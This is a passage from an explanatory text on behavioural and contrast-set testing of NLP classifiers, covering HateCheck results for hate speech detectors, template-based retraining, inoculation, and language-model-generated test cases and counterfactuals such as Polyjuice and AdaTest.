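*CheckList* demonstrated its method on three general tasks. When a system is built for one purpose, its testers can also ask the people who deal with its mistakes what to test. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) did this in *HateCheck* for hate speech detectors, which online platforms use to find posts to remove or review.

HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a group protected on the basis of race, religion, gender, disability or a similar trait, or at people because they belong to such a group. By this definition, "You make me sick" and "Artists are parasites to our society" are abusive but not hate speech.

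### How the researchers chose and wrote the tests

Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations, most of which monitor and report online hate. Most interviewees had been targets of online hate. The researchers asked what moderation systems get wrong and turned the recurring answers into functionalities, their term for single behaviors to test. Several interviewees worried about counter-speech, or replies that oppose hate. One said people quote a hateful post to call out its author, "but that will get picked up by the system".

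The interviews and earlier research produced a list of 59 functionalities. Röttger and colleagues kept 29, dropping those that require images, other languages or the surrounding conversation, and those without a clear gold label. They left out humor, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

In CheckList's terms, all 29 tests are minimum functionality tests (MFTs). Eighteen consist of hateful sentences and 11 of non-hateful sentences that resemble them. For example, "I hate immigrants" is contrasted with "I love immigrants", and a sentence that dehumanizes a group is contrasted with one that quotes and condemns it. As in a contrast set, the non-hateful sentences keep a detector from passing by flagging every sentence that mentions immigrants.

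Most of the cases come from 460 templates, which the researchers filled with slurs or with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They wrote another 406 cases individually. Five trained annotators judged each case, and at least four of them agreed with the gold label in 99.4% of cases. The researchers removed the other 22 cases and all other cases from the same templates, so that each group would still appear equally often, which left 3,728 cases.

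Agreement is this high partly because disputed topics were avoided. It is more surprising for reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, because whether a slur is reclaimed often depends on who is speaking, and a single sentence may not show that.

### What four detectors flagged

Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models, which they had trained on tweets published by Davidson and colleagues in 2017 and Founta and colleagues in 2018. In December 2020 and January 2021, they also tested two commercial services, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of sentences each detector flagged as hateful, calculated from the published accuracies. A good detector would have a high figure in the first row of each pair and a low one in the second.

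| Test | Gold label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike ("I hate [group]") | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Praise ("I love [group]") | Not hateful | 78.3 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Negated praise ("[Group] lives do not matter") | Hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Not hateful | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 |
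| Dehumanizing statement | Hateful | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 |
| Slur used as an insult | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 60.5 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 81.5 |
| Hate with profanity | Hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Profanity without hate | Not hateful | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The Davidson model showed excessive invariance, flagging "I love [group]" sentences almost as often as "I hate [group]" sentences. It also flagged 79.4% of neutral statements such as "We are a group of [group]", so a group's name seems to be enough to trigger it in most cases. Perspective flagged only 15.9% of the neutral statements, but on the negation tests it flagged hateful and non-hateful sentences at practically the same rate.

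SiftNinja correctly classified 96.2% of the non-hateful sentences that negate hate, but only because it flagged almost nothing without a slur. It flagged a slightly smaller share of the hateful sentences with negation. A high score on one functional test can therefore be misleading unless one also checks the contrasting test.

All four detectors flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as slurs used as insults. The two tests use different mixes of words, though, and results depended heavily on the word. The Davidson model's 39.5% accuracy on reclaimed slurs combines 100% on "bitch", 89.5% on a reclaimed form of the n-word, and 0% on "queer" and two forms of a slur for gay men. The model had evidently learned to flag particular words regardless of whether speakers were reclaiming them.

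A detector that relied on group names would pass both of Röttger and colleagues' profanity tests. Their examples of harmless profanity, such as a complaint about forgotten keys, don't mention a protected group, while their example of hateful profanity does. This weakens their evidence that three of the detectors, which did well on both tests, can distinguish different uses of a swear word.

### Overall accuracy and the mix of cases

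The Davidson model scored 63.2% on the whole suite, the Founta model 60.2%, Perspective 76.6% and SiftNinja 33.2%. Since 68.8% of the cases are hateful, a program that flagged everything would have scored higher than all of them except Perspective. If hateful and non-hateful cases counted equally, the Founta model would score 57.0% and the Davidson model 55.8%.

Ordinary test sets have the opposite imbalance. Only 5.8% of the Davidson tweets are hateful, so a detector that never flags anything is right 94.2% of the time. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) retrained the Davidson model, and it reached 90.6% accuracy on held-out tweets. It did worse than a detector that flags nothing partly because the training procedure deliberately gives the rare hateful tweets extra weight. That weighting may also explain some of the model's false alarms on HateCheck.

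### Who each error harms

When a detector flags a reclaimed slur or a neutral statement about a group, it penalizes the people moderation should protect. A platform that acted on the Davidson model's output would remove most posts in which people simply say they belong to one of these groups. Flagging counter-speech silences people who object to hate, and the hateful post they quote may stay up if its author has disguised it. Adding spaces between letters got 56.1% of hateful sentences past the Davidson model and 26.0% past Perspective.

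Missed hate speech harms the people it targets, and some detectors miss more of it for some groups than for others. On templates that differ only in the group they name, the Davidson model scored 34.9% for women and between 69% and 74% for the other six groups. SiftNinja, which rarely flagged anything, scored about 25% on these templates, so roughly a quarter of them must be non-hateful. Most of the Davidson model's errors on sentences about women must therefore be missed hate. Its perfect score on reclaimed uses of "bitch" may likewise reflect a failure to treat that word as a sign of hate. The Founta model scored lowest for disabled people, at 37.1%, while Perspective scored about 80% for every group.

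The two BERT models have the same architecture, so these differences must come mainly from their training data. A platform using Perspective can also trade one error for the other by changing the score above which a sentence counts as hateful. The tests used a cutoff of 50%, and a higher one would flag fewer sentences, both hateful and non-hateful.

### Ten more languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 36,582 cases in total. Native speakers with experience in hate speech research adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally. The new suite omits reclaimed slurs and innocent words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. It therefore can't test whether models wrongly flag reclaimed slurs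 as hateful, one of the main harms that the English suite revealed.

Its labels are also less certain. Three annotators reviewed each case and disagreed with the gold labels more often than the English annotators had. The language experts attributed most of the disagreement to annotators not following the guidelines, so they kept every case. They also published the individual judgments so that users can filter the data.

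The researchers trained one multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets and tested it in all ten languages. They report macro F1, which averages the scores for hateful and non-hateful cases, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. The model scored highest on held-out tweets in Spanish, at 84.7, but only 69.5 on the Spanish functional tests. It detected under 44% of hateful Spanish sentences with slurs, its worst result on slurs in any language. Mandarin had the best overall score on the functional tests, 71.5, although the model had seen no Mandarin hate speech data. The suites differ somewhat between languages, so this ranking is rough.

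The model handled negated hate poorly in every language, with accuracy ranging from 10.0% in Hindi to 43.6% in Mandarin. Other errors varied much more between languages. The model correctly classified 88.6% of neutral statements about groups as non-hateful in Polish but only 44.3% in Arabic. People can also mix languages in ways that these suites don't cover. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) added six multilingual functionalities to 28 Hindi ones, and every model tested did very poorly on the added cases.

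These results describe classifiers from 2020 to 2022. The same tests work on any system that returns a label, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied the multilingual suite to a general-purpose chatbot.

### Repairing a detector with templates

Developers can also use the examples from a test suite that finds errors as training data. Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft used CheckList to test and then retrain an in-house detector of offensive content, as described in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*. The detector covered hate speech and other content, including insults to individuals, calls for violence, sexual content and requests for dangerous information. Its developers had trained it on 481,000 examples, and it had an F1 score of 79.9 on a benchmark of 10,000.

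One annotator wrote templates for each kind of content. The detector missed 47.4% of offensive statements about individuals but only 22.8% of those about groups, perhaps because it had not seen many of the names in training. It missed 44.7% of the sexual content and 6% of the requests for dangerous information. It missed 59.1% when a sentence had two typos.

Bhatt and colleagues then added 60% of the template sentences to the original training data, retrained the detector and tested it on the remaining 40%. The failure rate fell below 5% for every kind of content except statements about individuals, where it fell to 22.2%. The benchmark score hardly changed. Because the training and test sentences came from the same templates, the researchers had four more people write templates independently and repeated the procedure with each set. The table gives failure rates in percent, and the last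 column is an average over the four detectors retrained on other people's templates.

| Templates used for testing | Original detector | Retrained on the same person's templates | Retrained on another person's templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 38.0 | 4.0 | 32.1 |
| Set 2 | 20.1 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| Set 3 | 28.2 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Set 4 | 26.4 | 0.0 | 19.4 |
| Set 5 | 34.1 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Average | 29.4 | 0.8 | 21.2 |

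Retraining nearly eliminated failures on familiar templates but removed only about a quarter of the failures on unfamiliar ones. It helped in all 20 pairings of a retrained detector with someone else's templates, so the detectors learned something more general, but most of the apparent improvement was specific to the familiar templates.

Even the more general gain may have come with more false alarms. Bhatt and colleagues had asked for templates that produce offensive text, partly because missing such text seemed worse than a few false alarms. The added sentences therefore included few inoffensive contrasts like "I love immigrants", and a detector could reduce its failure rate by flagging more short sentences that name a person or group. Precision on the benchmark fell slightly for two of the five retrained detectors and rose slightly for the other three, so there was no large general increase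 in false alarms. But the benchmark resembles the original training data and may contain few such short sentences. Running the retrained detectors on HateCheck's non-hateful cases would have been a better check.

Each set contained 18 to 25 templates and took one person between half a day and two days to write. The annotators had graduate-level knowledge of language processing but still found it hard to invent templates from scratch. Retraining took most of the computing, because each of the five new detectors had to be trained on the full original data plus about 50,000 template sentences. Training only on the new sentences would have taken less computing, but the researchers avoided this because they feared that the detector would overfit to them.

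### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, had used that cheaper option as a diagnostic tool. They wanted to know whether a model fails a challenge set because its training data lacked such examples or because it can't learn to handle them. Their method is to continue training the model on a small number of challenge examples and then test it on both the original test set and the rest of the challenge set. They distinguish three outcomes:

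- **The gap closes.** The model now does well on both sets, so its original training data probably lacked variety.
- **Nothing changes.** The model can't adapt, which suggests a weakness in the model itself.
- **The original score falls.** The challenge set conflicts with the original data in some way, for example because it has its own artifacts.

Suppose a model scores 75% on the original test set and 45% on the challenge set, a gap of 30 points. If the extra training raises its challenge set score to 72% and leaves its original score at 75%, the gap shrinks to 3 points, a 90% reduction.

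Liu and colleagues tested two small NLI networks that predate BERT. ESIM closed over 90% of the performance gap on the test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis after training on 100 examples. Neither network improved much on misspelled words, even when ESIM had access to individual letters.

On a test of numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, but its score on the original test set dropped substantially. A network is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few examples, but ESIM didn't need to, because three simple rules get over 80% of the test right. For example, about 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral.

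The same doubt applies to the first outcome. A network trained on 100 hypotheses ending in "and false is not true" may learn only to ignore that phrase and still misinterpret an ordinary "not". Closing the gap shows that the original failure was easy to fix, but not that the network handles negation in general.

Röttger and colleagues suggest inoculation as a way to find the source of HateCheck failures. Liu and colleagues warn that inoculation is uninformative if nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, because the model can just learn to predict that label, and each HateCheck test has only one gold label. Someone who inoculated a detector with negated hate alone might teach it that sentences with "no" and a group name are harmless. The training examples would have to include both the hateful and the non-hateful side of each contrast.

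*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) later found the third outcome in reasoning about tables. Training RoBERTa on 100 to 300 edited examples improved its scores on similar edited examples but lowered them on the original test sets.

### Holding out whole functionalities

Inoculation trains and tests on the same kinds of example, so it can't show whether a repair extends to behaviors missing from the suite. Luz de Araujo and Roth tested this by training BERT on HateCheck with part of the suite left out: first one functionality at a time, then one of the seven target groups, then one of the 11 classes of related functionalities. When they left out only non-hateful sentences that negate hate, the model still trained on hateful sentences with negation, but leaving out the negation class removed both.

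Training on HateCheck significantly improved accuracy on functionalities and groups the model had not trained on. The same templates appeared in training with other groups' names, which explains the improvement for new groups. Accuracy on new classes did not change significantly. Luz de Araujo and Roth describe this as a decrease in their abstract, but the p-values of 0.72 and 0.17 are compatible with no effect.

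Performance on real tweets fell significantly after training on HateCheck, and individual examples suggest why. One harmless tweet requesting a scholarship had a space after every letter. The model gave it a 98.5% probability of being non-hateful before the training and 1.4% afterward. Sentences with spaces between letters are always hateful in HateCheck, so the model had learned a new annotation artifact from the suite. It also learned something useful, as it now classified an insult to men as hateful, although HateCheck has no cases about men.

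Luz de Araujo and Roth later measured the same effect on three other tasks, using the CheckList suites. The table shows results for BERT models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and suite cases. Each figure is the harmonic mean of the average pass rate on the suite and the score on the ordinary test set, so a model scores well only if both are high.

| Task | No training on the suite | Tested on familiar functionalities | On new functionalities | On new classes | On new test types |
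|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

Training on the suite raised scores on familiar functionalities by about 20 points in every task. For sentiment, most of this gain carried over to new functionalities, and about a third of it to new classes. For reading comprehension, almost none carried over, and the score on new classes fell below that of a model not trained on the suite. Luz de Araujo and Roth also tried seven methods meant to improve generalization, including stronger regularization and algorithms that treat each functionality as a separate environment. No method was best across all tasks and scores, and the researchers advise against training on behavioral tests for now.

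When tests contrast, a new functionality can be harder for a model than a new class of functionalities. The duplicate-question suite has one test that reverses the names in mutual relations ("dating") and another that reverses them in one-sided relations ("lying to"), with opposite gold labels. A model trained on only one of these tests may learn that reversed names always mean "duplicate", or always mean "different", and then fail every case of the other test. A model trained on neither doesn't learn the false rule. Developers run the same risk if they train on only one side of HateCheck's pairs.

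A model can also pass tests without learning the task. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained a sentiment model on ordinary reviews and then only on invariance and directional expectation tests. A model that always gives the same answer passes most of these tests. After this training, the model classified 95% of ordinary film-review sentences as negative, although only 47% were. It classified almost all of the suite's labeled sentences as positive, although 43% were negative.

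## Test cases and rewrites generated by language models

Writing test cases by hand takes time and imagination. From 2021, researchers increasingly used language models to write them. The models can produce thousands of sentences with little effort, but the labels may be wrong. Some researchers have people label the sentences afterward, some compute the labels from structured data, and others assume that each sentence fits the label they requested.

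### Polyjuice: generated edits with human labels

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences, so that it would edit a sentence instead of continuing it. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one of eight control codes, which name kinds of edit. They include negation, quantifier ("a dog" becomes "three dogs"), shuffle, insert, delete and restructure (passive becomes active).
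2. Mark blanks where the edit should go. Given the negation code and "It is ___ great for ___", Polyjuice can write "It is not great for children." If the user gives no code or blanks, Polyjuice chooses them.
3. Discard versions that GPT-2 rates as much less probable than the original.
4. Select versions that differ from each other in the words changed, the code and the sentence structure.
5. Show crowd workers the original and its label, and have them label three new versions and reject unnatural ones.

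Models trained without the codes fill the blank in "It is ___ great for kids" with "also" or "fun and" instead of "not". Workers judged that 76% to 86% of the sampled sentences were likely to come from a native speaker.

Polyjuice rewrites text without aiming for a particular label. Depending on the task, 40% to 63% of the labeled versions kept the original's label, and the rest could go into contrast sets. MiCE, a generator from about the same time, does aim for a particular label. According to the survey *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022), it gives T5 a partly masked text and the opposite label, then searches for the amount of masking and the replacements that change the tested model's prediction. These edits may not change the gold label.

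The table gives the accuracy of one publicly available classifier per task on the Polyjuice contrast sets, in percent.

| Task | Originals | Edited versions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.8 | 84.9 | 76.1 |
| NLI | 91.6 | 72.3 | 56.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 87.5 | 75.3 | 61.1 |

Wu and colleagues point out that the drops resemble those on the expert sets. The consistency figures are harder to compare, because some originals probably have several edited versions, which lowers consistency. With one edit per original, consistency on sentiment would be at least 78.7% (93.8 + 84.9 − 100), but the reported figure is lower, and the other two figures are also below their minimums.

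Wu and colleagues compared RoBERTa models trained on the same total number of examples. Some were trained only on ordinary examples, while others had 1,574 to 2,000 of those examples replaced with counterfactuals.

| Test set | Ordinary data | With human rewrites | With Polyjuice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: tweets (Sentiment140) | 88.9 | – | 90.7 |
| Sentiment: Yelp | 90.0 | – | 90.1 |
| Sentiment: crowd-revised IMDb | 86.5 | – | 89.7 |
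| NLI: MultiNLI, first part | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| NLI: simple word inferences | 86.4 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| Duplicate questions: PAWS | 37.0 | – | 38.7 |

Polyjuice helped most on test sets that differ from the training data or contain edits, and did little for ordinary reviews or MultiNLI. It learned some of its edits from Kaushik and colleagues' rewrites, so part of the gain on revised reviews may reflect a shared style, although Wu and colleagues excluded data related to their tests. In a pilot study on NLI and duplicate questions, adding random edits helped no more than adding ordinary data, so the researchers had to place the blanks at particular patterns, such as prepositions.

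The clearest advantage of generated rewrites is that they save time. An NLI label took about 36 seconds after quality checks, while Kaushik and colleagues' workers took roughly two minutes to write a rewrite. With many versions of each sentence, Wu and colleagues could also compare forms of negation. Adding "not" or "n't" to a neutral hypothesis changed RoBERTa's prediction to contradiction about 43% of the time, while replacing "a" or "the" with "no" did so 92.8% of the time. Some of the changed predictions are correct, but a person writing a single negated version would probably not have noticed the difference between the two forms.

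### AdaTest: searching for failures and repairing them

Polyjuice edits existing sentences without regard to the model under test. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, instead let that model's mistakes guide the generator. A test in their tool, AdaTest, consists of an input and an expectation, such as "I am a racial minority" and "not negative". The testing loop runs as follows:

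1. AdaTest puts about seven existing tests on one topic into a prompt for GPT-3, with the ones that the tested model does worst on near the end, where they influence the output most.
2. GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 similar tests.
3. AdaTest runs them on the tested model and sorts them by how badly the model fails.
4. A person reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics. These tests go into the next prompt.

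The person's judgment matters because sorting by failure also brings invalid tests to the top. The user rejected one test in which GPT-3 proposed "I am tired of being silenced" with the expectation "not negative". If the suggestions are valid, the loop can lead from a test the model passes to one it fails. One user began with "This is not good", which Microsoft's sentiment service rated as having no chance of being positive. A few rounds later, the service rated "I didn't think the eggs were very good" 94% likely to be positive.

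Ten people with experience in language processing tested this service and a GPT-2 text completer, spending eight minutes on each combination of model, topic and tool. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, and did worse with AdaTest in only one of 80 comparisons. They also found failures on plainly positive sentences, such as "I really like this place", which the service rated neutral, although CheckList's own test of such sentences had a failure rate of only 4%.

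The second study had 24 participants without technical training, half progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective, the moderation service from the HateCheck experiments, rated toxic. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as when writing all the statements themselves. Everyone used AdaTest second, so practice may explain some of the gain, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate its effect at a factor of 2.5 at most.

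This study also shows that a label can still be wrong after a person approves it. Six more participants judged whether it would be appropriate for them to post statements that supposedly represented their political side. They accepted statements by people who shared their politics about twice as often as statements by people who were role-playing those politics. The AdaTest interface also lacked a way to express doubt about a model's output. A later version, described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), added a "Not sure" option.

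Ribeiro and Lundberg repair a model by training it on the failed tests mixed with an equal amount of original data. They then run the testing loop again to look for new bugs, because the model often learns a shortcut from the first repair. For example, a RoBERTa model had labeled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After training on those statements, it began to label "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. The next round of training adds such sentences with the correct label.

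They compared this with training on 50 CheckList examples per topic, using six topics for each task. They counted a topic as broken if its failure rate in the CheckList suite rose significantly, from below 20% to above 20%. AdaTest repaired the chosen topics and some others, usually without breaking any, while the CheckList examples often broke other topics. AdaTest data from the first round alone also tended to break topics, so repeating the loop seems to matter more than varied sentences. The table gives accuracy after training on all six topics.

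| Test set | Before repair | CheckList examples | AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions: ordinary | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Duplicate questions: PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment: ordinary | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment: DynaSent | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

Training on CheckList examples lowered the model's score on PAWS by 11.5 points. PAWS consists of question pairs that share most of their words, so the drop suggests that the templates taught the model to rely more on word overlap. A model trained on thousands of labeled Polyjuice examples scored 37.8% on PAWS. That training repaired two topics and broke one, while AdaTest, with about 250 labels, repaired eleven and broke none. Ribeiro and Lundberg acknowledge that AdaTest may have caused bugs that none of these tests cover.

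### Contrast sets computed from scene graphs

A program can supply the label if it has a description of the facts the question is about. *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Each photograph comes with a scene graph, which lists its objects, their attributes and their relative positions.

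For example, the answer to "Is there a fence near the puddle?" is yes. The program recognizes the pattern "Is there X near the Y?", picks another object, such as a wall, and checks that the graph contains no wall, so the answer to "Is there a wall near the puddle?" must be no. To change a relation, the program replaces "to the left of" with "to the right of", which also reverses the answer. It skips edits that would make a question unanswerable. Six patterns like these covered about 29,000 validation questions, or 22% of the total.

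This solves the labeling problem because the answer can be looked up in the graph, without a person or language model having to judge what the new sentence means. But errors in the graph can produce wrong labels. If an annotator left out a wall that is visible in the photograph, the computed "no" is wrong. In a check of 553 pairs, people agreed with the gold answer for 72.3% of the edited questions and 76.6% of the originals. Bitton and colleagues attribute most of this difference to mismatches between graphs and photographs.

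Two of the best models available at the time did much worse on the edited questions. MAC's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 51.5% and LXMERT's from 83.9% to 67.2%. On questions with a reversed relation, MAC scored 38%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing yes or no. It must often have repeated its original answer, which is excessive invariance. Because the program can make as many edits as needed, Bitton and colleagues could also measure how set size affects consistency. LXMERT's consistency fell from 63.4% with one edit per question to 46.1% with up to five, while its accuracy on the edits hardly changed.

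Adding 80,000 edited questions to the training data raised LXMERT's accuracy on edited questions to 77.2% and MAC's to 68.4%, but lowered their accuracy on the original questions by 1.3 and 0.5 points, respectively. The training and test edits follow the same six patterns, so these results provide little evidence about other kinds of edit.

### Rewriting clinical notes in another doctor's style

Some rewrites should leave the label alone. If a hospital sends patients with a certain condition to a certain doctor, a classifier may learn to diagnose the condition from that doctor's writing style, and will then fail at other hospitals. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, try to break this correlation by estimating how each note would look if another caregiver had written it. Every version keeps the patient's diagnosis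 as its label. Over all *N* notes and *K* caregivers, the classifier minimizes

average loss = (1/NK) · Σᵢ Σ_c loss(h(x̂ᵢ(c)), yᵢ)

where *h* is the classifier, *yᵢ* the diagnosis and *x̂ᵢ*(*c*) the estimate of note *i* as caregiver *c* would have written it. If the estimates are right, style no longer predicts the diagnosis in the augmented data.

The danger is that a rewrite changes more than style. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A model that imitates this caregiver's notes may invent a blood pressure reading for someone else's patient. Feder and colleagues therefore match patients with similar medications and laboratory results. For the clinical experiments, they used a method from economics called difference in differences. They take a matched patient whose discharge summary caregiver *c* wrote, measure how that summary differs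 from an earlier note, and add the difference to the earlier note of the patient in question:

x̂ᵢ(c) = xᵢ,earlier + (xⱼ − xⱼ,earlier)

These operations act on the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent notes, so they produce no rewritten text whose diagnosis a person could confirm. The method assumes that *c* would have changed both patients' notes in the same way.

Augmentation raised precision in recognizing clinical conditions by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 on notes from other hospitals. Simply asking a language model for more examples helped less than any method designed to handle such shifts in the data, including reweighting the original notes.

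Feder and colleagues prompted a language model to rewrite restaurant reviews. They selected training reviews so that mentioning the food correlated with the rating, and had the model rewrite each review as a more or less talkative customer might have written it. On reviews where the correlation no longer held, accuracy was 64% with ordinary training, 62% with unguided augmentation, 68% with reweighting and 75% with the matched rewrites. The gain suggests that most rewrites still fit the original rating, but a classifier can also improve when a fair number of labels are wrong.

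### How often people confirm a changed label

Prompting a large language model to edit an example so that its label changes is easier than training a generator to do it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), for example, gives the model a premise, a hypothesis and a target label, and tells it to edit only the premise, changing as little as possible. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) found the results satisfactory for most of four tasks, including sentiment and NLI, but weak for identifying relations between named entities.

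In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) checked such labels with 90 native English speakers. Five models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, rewrote texts using two published prompting methods, FIZLE and FLARE. At least two people labeled each of 45 rewrites for every combination of model, method and dataset. The table gives the average share of rewrites whose label had changed, with the range over the five models.

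| Dataset | FIZLE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (four topics) | 73% (62–84) | 76% (71–87) |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 55% (42–67) | 61% (51–73) |
| SNLI | 100% | 100% |

On SST-2, people judged that about four in ten rewrites kept the original sentiment. Success was easier on SNLI, which has three labels, because any label other than the original counted as a change. Even so, the perfect score on SNLI (450 out of 450) is suspicious, because the annotators agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

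Many studies use a judge model instead of people. Even the best judge in *Truth or Twist?* differed from the human rate by 22.8 points on average. Models from another family that had not been trained on the dataset agreed with people most often. BERT and RoBERTa models trained on the dataset agreed less often, though they were generally more accurate on ordinary examples. Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the judges' labels, and these classifiers tended to be better when the judge was closer to the human results.

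The size of the edits depends on the task. In *iFlip* (2026), Wang, Wang and Feldhus have a language model revise its rewrite of a text several times, with feedback on each failed attempt, until a BERT classifier's prediction changes. With Llama 3.3 70B and written feedback, 99.6% of the rewritten film reviews changed BERT's prediction, and their average similarity to the originals was 0.90 (a separate model measured similarity, and 1 means the same meaning). For news topics, 90% of the rewrites changed the prediction, but the average similarity was only 0.53, apparently because turning a sports story into a business story requires replacing much of its content.

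These rates measure how BERT responds to the edits, so they can be too high or too low. An edit that fools BERT without changing the right answer counts as a success, although it is an adversarial example and would be mislabeled if added to training data with the target label. The user study in *iFlip* doesn't establish how often this happens, because its three participants rated qualities such as feasibility on ten examples. *iFlip* does report that adding the rewrites to training data improved accuracy on both original and human-edited test sets.

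The opposite error is more likely in NLI, where only 57% of edited premises changed BERT's prediction. BERT also kept its answer too often on Kaushik and colleagues' human-written premises, so some of the edits that left its prediction unchanged may be good edits that BERT misjudged. A researcher who discards them loses the examples that would best reveal excessive invariance.

### Can a generator test a model like itself?

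Gardner and colleagues noted that a program able to reliably change the right answer can usually do the task already, so it could serve as the classifier itself. This circularity matters when the generator and the tested model are the same or closely related. It is harmless when the purpose is to test a cheaper model or one already in use, and it doesn't affect the scene graph method, whose program uses annotations that the tested model isn't given.

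Even a model that does a task well may write poor contrast sets for it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change. They nearly always succeeded, but with edits far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible edit, they changed too little and usually kept their answer. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B solved a word problem correctly and then rewrote it to make the answer 25, but answered 26 when given the new version.

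A bigger problem is that the generator and the tested model can make the same mistakes. If a generator treats "supposed to be fantastic" as praise, it may use the phrase in a positive rewrite, and a similar model can pass the test by misreading it the same way. In *Truth or Twist?*, for example, Llama 3 70B used FIZLE to rewrite SST-2 examples and classified about 86% of its own rewrites as having a changed label, but people confirmed the change in only 42% of a sample. If both rates held for the same rewrites, the model would score 86% against the intended labels. Against the human labels, it could score at most 56%, by being right about all 42% that had changed and the 14% it called unchanged.

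All seven judges, including BERT and Microsoft's Phi-4, put the share of changed labels between 74% and 86%, so a judge from another model family would not have revealed the discrepancy with the human rate. Either quite different models make the same mistakes on these rewrites, or the human rate, which is based on 45 short texts, is too low.

If people only correct the labels on generated examples, the dataset will still lack any case the generator never produced. In *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023) let people revise GPT-3's suggestions as well as label them, and gave them an estimate of how hard each one was for a model. A model trained on WANLI, a dataset written partly by GPT-3, got only about 30% of a small set of these examples right. The set favored difficult examples, so this figure isn't an estimate of general accuracy.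 The result does suggest that people can turn GPT-3's output into examples that expose weaknesses that remain after training on GPT-3's text.

Some gaps in coverage come from stopping too early. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) examined a duplicate-question model that Ribeiro and Lundberg had repaired with AdaTest until they had trouble finding more failures. The paper's tool, CoDev, found about five more kinds of bug for each concept they had worked on. Both tools use GPT-3, so GPT-3 could generate tests that exposed the remaining bugs.

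## Altered benchmark questions for large language models

Most of the classifiers in the earlier experiments were trained on a single dataset, such as SNLI or the IMDb reviews, where researchers could look for the cause of a failure. Researchers have since applied the same kinds of edit to large language models that solve a task from instructions or a few examples in a prompt. Failures are harder to explain in these models because they learned from a huge mixture of text that developers rarely publish. If a model treats "not excellent" as praise, outsiders can't count how often "excellent" appears with each label in its training text.

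Results also depend on the prompt, since a different instruction or different worked examples can turn a failure into a success. The model may also have seen the test questions during training, because researchers publish them on the web. This problem, known as contamination, can raise the score on the original questions, so that a drop on altered ones looks like weak reasoning. Once the altered questions are public too, contamination can raise the score on them and hide a real weakness.

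*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a 2022 Stanford project that compared many prompted models under the same conditions, made early use of contrast sets with large language models. It measured robustness using Gardner and colleagues' expert edits for IMDb and BoolQ, along with typos and other small changes to the text. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, consider this a limited check because it covers only a small subset of the contrast sets. Both sets had also been public since 2020, so later models may have trained on them. Much of the later work alters mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check.

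### New names and numbers

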